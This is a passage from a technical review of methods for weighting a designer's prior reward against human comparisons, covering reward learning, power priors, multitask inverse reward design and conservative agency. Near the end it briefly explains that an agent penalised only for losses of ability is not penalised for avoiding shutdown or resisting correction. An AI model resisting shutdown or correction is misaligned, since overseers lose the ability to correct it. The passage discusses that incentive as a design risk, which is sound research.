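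Fifteen labels are too few to distinguish these two judges. If the true squared correlation is 0.2 and the scores are roughly normal, the correlation measured from 15 labels will usually fall between −0.08 and 0.78. At the low end, the judge would look useless and λ would be near zero, while at the high end the squared correlation would be 0.61. With 50 labels, the range is still 0.19 to 0.65. Arawjo therefore pulls the estimated weight towards a more stable target, refuses to report results with fewer than 15 human labels and advises collecting at least 30 for each condition.

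Accepting any judge that has high agreement with human labels isn't a safe substitute for this correction, because such a judge can still miss a difference. In a constructed example, Arawjo compares two styles of feedback using an AI judge that favours long answers. The judge's agreement with the human labels is 0.83, where 1 is perfect, but its scores show no difference between the styles. With the correction, the shorter style is better by 1.43 points out of 25.

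In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) bring the idea closer to reward learning. They estimate Bradley–Terry scores for language models from human comparisons, and let earlier answers influence which models people compare next. To correct for this, they divide each comparison's contribution by the probability of choosing that pair. They also use the data to set a separate weight on the AI judge for each pair of models.

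Sargent and colleagues prove that, as the number of comparisons grows without limit, using the judge never gives a higher variance than using human answers alone. The theorem doesn't cover a sample of 50 comparisons. Ten models form 45 pairs, so 50 comparisons would provide about one answer for each weight. They also prove that an imperfect judge can't replace random exploration, so the platform has to keep some randomness in its choice of pairs. A learner that asks only about behaviour its prior favours would break that condition. However, their method ranks a fixed set of models, so nothing optimises the scores it learns.

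Giving all predictions the same weight can lose useful information. Xu and Sun construct a case in which the predictions are positively correlated with the true values in one half of the data and negatively correlated in the other. The overall covariance is zero, so the best single weight λ is also zero. Using only the predictions from the first half reduces the variance by up to 16%. A prior reward might likewise rank long deliveries correctly and short ones backwards, and a learner with one weight would discard both rankings.

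### Priors that steer a search or an agent

Bayesian optimisation looks for the best settings of a system, such as the learning rate for a large neural network, when each trial takes a lot of time or resources. The user may have a prior about where the best settings lie. As in the bandit problems, a wrong prior also affects which options the learner tries.

πBO, a method Carl Hvarfner and colleagues introduced in 2022, multiplies the appeal of each setting by the user's prior for it, raised to the power b/n, where n is the number of trials and b reflects the user's confidence. The prior's influence therefore fades on a fixed schedule, whether the prior is right or wrong. If b is 10 and the prior favours one setting over another by 100 to 1, that ratio applies in full at the tenth trial but has fallen to 1.6 to 1 by the hundredth.

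DynaBO, which Lukas Fehring and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets users add priors during the search and includes a check that can reject misleading ones. In their experiments, DynaBO rejected or overcame misleading priors and remained competitive with a search that had no prior. The check relies on trials the search has already made, so it has little evidence to use if none of them were near the region the user recommends. Each trial returns a measured score, which is more informative than a person's choice between two behaviours.

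BiPaRS, a 2020 method by Yujing Hu and colleagues, works with actual reward functions. It starts from a shaping reward, an extra reward that a designer adds to guide an agent whose true reward arrives rarely. The agent maximises

true reward + z(s, a) × shaping reward

where the weight z depends on the state s and the action a. Training alternates between two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns a policy from the combined reward. At the upper level, the program adjusts z so that the resulting policy earns more true reward. In tests on balancing a pole and on simulated walking, the method learned to ignore unhelpful shaping rewards and could even turn harmful ones into useful guidance.

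Of these designs, this one comes closest to correcting a designer's reward, but the upper level requires the true reward, which a preference learner doesn't have. Substituting a reward learned from comparisons would be risky, because z would come to favour any errors in that reward. People could instead compare the policies that different weights produce, but each change to z would require new training and new comparisons.

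### Gates or continuous weights?

Zou and Liu's results favour continuous weights, but the gate and the mixture they compared differ in more than whether the weights are continuous. The gate used an accepted prior at its stated width, while the mixture performed almost exactly like a prior whose scale was set from the data. If the gate had also set the width from the data, accepting the humidity prior every time would have given a regret of 4.3% instead of 17.5%. Nobody has tested a gate that does this, so the audit doesn't show how much of the gate's regret comes from making a yes-or-no decision.

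The gate itself causes the jump in the robot's estimate between 15 and 16 votes, so a better width would only make the jump smaller. A continuous weight avoids it by giving the prior partial weight when the evidence is unclear, but still needs enough data to be accurate. Finer control is not always an improvement, since separate scales for each coefficient failed in the audit with 20 observations, and the weight on an AI judge is unstable with 15 labels.

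When the prior steers what the learner tries, a prior with a small weight can still lead it to a few bad behaviours. A gate prevents this by rejecting the prior entirely, which helps when each trial takes a lot of resources. But a wrongly rejected prior may have been the learner's only reason to try the best option.

Some continuous weights, including those in BiPaRS and in Sargent and colleagues' estimator, can become negative, which lets a learner benefit from a prior that ranks everything backwards. A gate or a mixture can only discard such a prior. But negative weights are dangerous when there is little feedback, because a few mistaken answers could reverse a prior that was right.

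## Setting the weight of a prior reward step by step

The procedure below gives an order in which a company that starts from a prior reward can rescale, test and discount it. The procedure combines methods already described, but nobody has published or tested it as a whole.

1. Put the prior reward on the scale of the comparisons.
2. Assign it an effective sample size.
3. Collect comparisons that include the behaviour the prior favours.
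4. Test for conflict.
5. Check how reliable the raters are.
6. Update the prior weight, either as a mixture probability or as extra variance.
7. Set a floor for the weight and a rule for when to stop asking.
8. Report the remaining weight to the designer.

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot holds two beliefs. The first is that people prefer faster deliveries, with the same prior as before, N(2, 0.5²). The second is that people prefer a robot that slows down near them, with a prior of N(1.5, 0.5²), which predicts that about 82% will choose the more careful of two deliveries. The company asks 20 people about each belief separately. Six of 20 choose the faster delivery and 16 of 20 choose the more careful one, so the designer seems to be badly wrong about speed and right about safety.

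### Scale and sample size

To set the scale, the company can show the designer several pairs of options and ask how many of 20 people would choose each option. It then fits one positive factor that converts differences in the prior reward into the log-odds implied by those predictions. This assumes that designers can predict votes at least roughly.

Fitting the factor to people's answers is riskier, because it works only if the prior ranks most pairs correctly. In the example, the factor that best fits both sets of answers is about zero, so the prior's error about speed would also remove its correct belief about safety before any conflict test.

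The effective sample size should depend on how wrong designers usually are. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) derives a general formula for the most that a historical data set should count, as an effective sample size:

d / (2D)

Here d is the number of unknown weights, and D measures how much the old and new populations differ per observation, in nats, a unit of information. If a designer typically predicts 88% when the truth is 73%, D is about 0.07 or 0.08, depending on which figure is the reference. A belief about one weight is then worth six or seven comparisons, whereas the designer's standard deviation of 0.5 implies at least 16. The calculation assumes that the next project resembles earlier ones, so it fails if the new robot works somewhere unfamiliar. The rest of the example keeps the designer's 0.5.

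### Comparisons the learner chooses for itself

The procedure's weakest assumption, taken from clinical trials, is that the data are chosen independently of the prior. Doctors enrol patients because they are ill, not to expose a fault in the historical controls. But a reward learner often chooses its own comparisons, and its prior influences the choice.

If the learner's model of choice is correct, selecting pairs on the basis of earlier answers doesn't invalidate Bayes' rule, but a wrong prior can still waste questions. Cuong, Ye and Lee (2016), in *Robustness of Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning Against Prior Misspecification*, prove a limit on this waste for learners that receive error-free answers. They measure usefulness as the share of prior probability that the answers rule out. For one common strategy, the expected usefulness is at least

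0.63 × the best achievable − 3.26 × the distance between the wrong prior and the true one

The distance runs from 0 to 2, and usefulness can't exceed 1, so the guarantee is empty by the time the distance reaches 0.19. The guarantee is reassuring for small errors, but not for a prior like the designer's for speed. Cuong and colleagues suggest mixing several candidate priors, which performed reasonably well in their experiments.

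A wrong model causes further trouble when the learner uses it both to select data and to fit them, as Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*. In three simulated problems, they got better predictions by selecting data that were informative, representative of later use, and likely to offset the model's errors. Their learners had the wrong kind of model, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, so the closest parallel in reward learning is a missing feature.

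*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) reports that assuming noisier observations reduces active learning bias. In preference learning, this remedy is dangerous because it can keep the data from correcting a wrong prior.

The company could instead divide its budget between random and targeted pairs. It would draw the random pairs from the deliveries the robot will make. The targeted pairs would compare the behaviour the prior favours with that of a reference policy, as in reward repair. The targeted pairs are more likely to expose a serious error, but they are a poor measure of the prior's overall quality because the company chose them to find faults.

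The conflict test then gives p = 0.00005 for speed and 0.88 for safety. Before discounting the speed prior, the company repeats some of the disputed pairs and adds questions with obvious answers. If the raters fail these checks, it should leave the prior weight alone and collect new answers. Even if they pass, the raters may still share a misunderstanding.

### One weight or several

The company now pairs each of the designer's priors with a vague alternative, N(0, 2²), and gives the designer's prior an initial weight of 0.5. If both of the designer's priors share one weight, the answers about speed divide the odds on them by about 1,260, and the answers about safety multiply those odds by 3.4. The shared weight falls to about 0.003, which discards the safety prior along with the speed prior. With separate weights, the speed prior's weight falls to 0.0008 and the safety prior's rises to 0.77.

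One compromise is to treat the designer's reliability, r, as unknown. Each belief is sound with probability r, and r is initially equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. One failure then lowers the learner's trust in the designer's other beliefs without eliminating it. Ohigashi and colleagues describe a similar structure for power priors, in which each old trial has its own exponent but all the exponents come from a common distribution.

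| Weights | Speed prior | Safety prior | Estimate for safety | Safety prior if nobody had been asked about safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared weight | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.29 | 0.0008 |
| Partly shared | 0.001 | 0.63 | 1.39 | 0.33 |
| Separate | 0.0008 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 0.50 |

All three versions give an estimate of −0.80 for speed, so the robot slows down. The shared weight does little harm to the estimate for safety, because 20 people have answered that question. But it raises the standard deviation from 0.42 to 0.54, as much as throwing away about 14 comparisons would.

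The last column shows a more serious failure of the shared weight. If the company had asked only about speed, the robot's probability that people prefer careful deliveries would be about 50% with a shared weight, compared with 67% with partly shared weights and 75% with separate weights. A learner that concentrates its questions on the prior's suspected faults could easily run into this problem.

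A shared weight can also keep a wrong belief from being discounted, as it did for the designer with nine correct beliefs and a wrong one about speed. Partly shared weights would reduce the weight on speed in that case from 0.98 to about 0.005.

Trial statisticians have tried pooling all the old studies under one weight and estimating each study's weight in isolation. *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (2017) calls both approaches naive. *Adaptively Combining Randomized and External Control Data Using a Mixture Prior* (2026) gives different parameters of the control group their own data-dependent weights.

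The drawback of separate weights is that each depends on few answers. Suppose the company spreads 40 comparisons evenly over ten beliefs, and the designer is exactly right that each has log-odds of 2. Two contrary answers out of four push a belief's weight below one half. Chance alone produces at least two in 7% of samples, so there is a 53% chance that at least one of the ten correct beliefs ends up with a weight below one half. In Zou and Liu's audit, separate scales for each coefficient also did badly with 20 observations.

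Separate weights also require comparisons in which the features vary independently. If every fast delivery passes close to people, the answers can't show whether the belief about speed or the one about distance is wrong. With ten beliefs and few comparisons, partly shared weights seem the most sensible choice, although nobody has tested the three versions against each other on a reward-learning task.

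Weights that respond to the data can still end up too high. *WOW* (2025) gives an example in which adaptive methods borrow too much from the prior even though it conflicts with the new data. A simple precaution is to calculate the weight for every possible result before collecting any data. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) does this for a planned control group of 50. With an initial weight of 0.2 on the vague component, the historical prior gains weight if there are six findings and starts to lose it at seven. Scientists can more easily judge whether seven findings should make them start doubting the historical data than whether 0.2 is the right initial weight.

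### A floor, a stopping rule and a report

A floor on the weight keeps early answers from eliminating a prior that later turns out to be right. Elimination is a particular risk with power priors, because even a trivial discrepancy eventually drives the estimated exponent to zero. A floor of 0.05 on the speed prior would change the robot's estimate only from −0.80 to −0.73, but the result would no longer be an exact posterior.

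Under Thompson sampling, the floor would also raise the share of fast deliveries the robot tries from about 5% to 9%, which keeps some evidence about speed coming in. The extra fast deliveries are tolerable if people merely dislike them. If the favoured behaviour might injure someone, the company should show people simulated videos of it and set the floor to zero for any robot that acts on the estimate.

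The company can stop asking questions when no reasonable initial weight would change what the robot does. The tipping point is an initial weight of 99.95% after six of 20, but only 94% after nine of 20. A company with an excellent designer might consider 94% reasonable and want more answers. It should set a maximum budget beforehand, so that nobody can keep asking until they get the answer they want. The stopping rule assumes that people have already seen the kinds of behaviour the robot will produce. Retraining can introduce new kinds, in which case the company has to start asking again.

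The report to the designer should cover each belief separately. Here the safety prior and its vague alternative together contributed about as much information as 15 comparisons, while the speed prior and its alternative contributed about as much as one. Ohigashi and colleagues distinguish a conflict with the old sources as a whole from a conflict with particular sources, and averaging the two weights would hide that distinction. The report should also include the raw votes, because a designer who sees that 14 of 20 people rejected fast deliveries may be able to explain why. The robot has to keep delivering parcels even if the designer doesn't respond.

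### Two confident sources that disagree

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies an agent that has two conflicting reward functions and can't tell which is wrong. In the paper's example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. One learning method infers her reward function from what she says and another from what she chooses, each with high confidence.

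The standard approach multiplies the two likelihoods, which assumes that the sources' errors are independent and that both models are right. If both likelihoods are narrow and far apart, every possible reward is very improbable under at least one of them, so at least one of the models must be wrong. The product is then tiny everywhere, but normalising it still produces a definite answer, just as averaging produced a confident +0.54 for the delivery robot.

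*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the independence assumption. The designer writes a separate proxy reward for each training environment, and the robot combines them and plans with the average. This is reasonable if each proxy suits its own environment, but the assumption fails if the designer makes the same mistake every time.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather have the agent retreat to a broader distribution. The agent in their setting has to earn reward now, learn more about the true reward, and remain able to pursue that reward later. They derive four requirements:

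1. The distribution should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other. One source may be right about speed and the other about safety.
2. It should include intermediate trade-offs. Suppose Alice's flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take nine, five, two and one hours. One source cares mostly about time and picks the $9 flight, and the other cares mostly about money and picks the $1 flight. If the truth lies between them, either of the other flights could be best.
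3. It should be informative about desirable behaviour. If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should too. The strong version applies this to each feature separately, so if both sources lead the agent to use soap when washing dishes, it need not ask about soap.
4. It should be balanced, so that the behaviour each source recommends appears about equally often.

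The first requirement is in tension with the strong version of the third. Taking weights from different sources can produce behaviour that neither source supports.

### From inverse reward design to the multitask version

Their solution extends a method for single proxy rewards. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a designer's reward as evidence about the true one. Designers usually test a reward in particular environments, so the method assumes that

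P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces in the training environment)

where β reflects the designer's skill. Their robot trains in a grid of dirt and grass and then meets lava, which the designer forgot to penalise. Every weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the robot remains uncertain about lava.

In one approximation, the robot computes how it would behave under the proxy reward, then proceeds as if it had seen β demonstrations of that behaviour, so β is another effective sample size. The robot then plans for the worst reward among samples from its posterior. In simulation, this made it enter lava much less often than a robot that took the proxy literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

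Multitask inverse reward design combines two rewards by way of the behaviour they produce. To draw one reward from the combined distribution, the program does the following:

1. Draw a share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, choosing the first source's reward for each with probability b and the second source's otherwise.
3. Find the single reward that best explains the whole set, as if one person had produced it.

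Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that an agent following any reward drawn this way visits each feature at a rate between the rates the two sources produce. On average, it therefore does no worse under the true reward than if it had followed the worse source. The guarantee applies to a planner that chooses better actions more often but not always, and that uses the same rationality parameter as the inference step.

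Averaging the reward functions themselves lacks this property. In one small example, the two sources lead to different states that share a third feature, but the average of their rewards leads to another state without that feature. Similarly, a fast and a slow delivery might both keep a parcel upright while a compromise between them tips it over.

A variant called MIRD-IF simulates behaviour from every feature-by-feature mix of the two rewards, which means 1,024 mixes when ten features are disputed. The table compares both versions with five simpler methods.

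| Method | Every mix of weights | Intermediate trade-offs | Keeps behaviour the sources share | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | No | No | If the whole behaviour matches | No |
| Multiply Gaussian likelihoods | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Weighted averages of the two rewards | No | No | If the whole behaviour matches | Roughly |
| Weighted averages of all mixes | Yes | Yes | Only if every mix agrees | Roughly |
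| Equal probability for each mix | Yes | No | Only if every mix agrees | Yes |
| Multitask inverse reward design | No | No | Feature by feature | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Only if every mix agrees | Yes |

### The kitchen experiments

The researchers tested the methods in a small simulated kitchen. Flour can become pasta or dough, dough can become cake or toast, and no step can be undone. The agent avoids actions that would reduce its ability to satisfy rewards in its distribution.

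In the first test, one source gave cake a reward of 3 and the other gave toast 3, while both gave pasta 1. Adding the two rewards made the agent finish a cake or toast. Multitask inverse reward design (MIRD) made it prepare dough and stop, which kept both cake and toast possible. MIRD-IF made it leave the flour alone, because one mix of the weights gives cake and toast zero and so favours pasta. Making dough is the right choice if one of the two sources is right about what to cook, but the agent should save the flour if each source has made its own mistake.

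When both sources favoured cake, the agent baked it under every method except the Gaussian one. The Gaussian method estimated cake's value at 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which left a 22% chance that cake was bad, so the agent did not bake it. The method's uncertainty came from a fixed setting, so agreement between the sources could not reduce it.

In the last test, one source rewarded toast much more strongly than the other rewarded cake. The two multitask methods were the least likely to favor toast merely because its reward was larger. Sometimes they made the agent do nothing, because the inference step had given dough a negative reward.

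These results come from five random seeds in one toy environment. The methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the researchers did not test how well the distributions help an agent choose questions. The balance requirement suits sources that deserve equal weight, but the designer no longer deserves an equal share after 14 of 20 people have rejected fast deliveries. The company could set the average of b to the designer's remaining weight, but nobody has tried this.

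### Asking, preserving choices and deferring

A broader distribution doesn't protect an agent that only maximises expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that when the agent can't learn anything more, maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average reward. The broader distribution helps only if the uncertainty changes what the agent does.

The agent can ask the human questions, as Shah and colleagues suggested. Krasheninnikov and colleagues add that the questions should be relevant and timely. For example, a household robot shouldn't ask about wall paint while it is baking a cake. Asking is most useful when the possible rewards recommend different actions and a mistake would have serious consequences.

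The agent can also preserve its choices. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

λ × change in the ability to achieve other goals / total ability to achieve them after doing nothing

The other goals can be random, and in one grid world five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. The constant λ sets the balance between caution and usefulness. If it is too small, harmful side effects return. If it is above 1, the agent in these experiments never reaches its goal, because the reward for doing so falls from 1 to 1 − λ, which is negative. The penalty arises because reaching the goal ends the run, and the agent can then achieve nothing else. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. They interpret λ loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong the reward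 might be, so a company could raise λ when the prior weight falls.

In the kitchen, the researchers applied the penalty only when the agent chose its next action. The agent could therefore begin a plan that would eventually use up the flour, then pause before the irreversible step. They also penalised only losses of ability, whereas Turner and colleagues had penalised gains as well, because an agent about to be switched off can increase its ability to achieve other goals by avoiding shutdown. If only losses count, the agent is not penalised for resisting correction in this way, which matters if a person is supposed to resolve the conflict.

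Finally, the agent can defer, leaving the disputed choice to a person or an established rule. The delivery robot could travel at the building's existing speed limit until the designer has seen the votes. If the designer was right, some parcels would arrive later than necessary. That delay is minor if fast deliveries frighten people or cause collisions, but it may not be minor for an urgent medical delivery. The company should therefore decide in advance which deliveries can wait.
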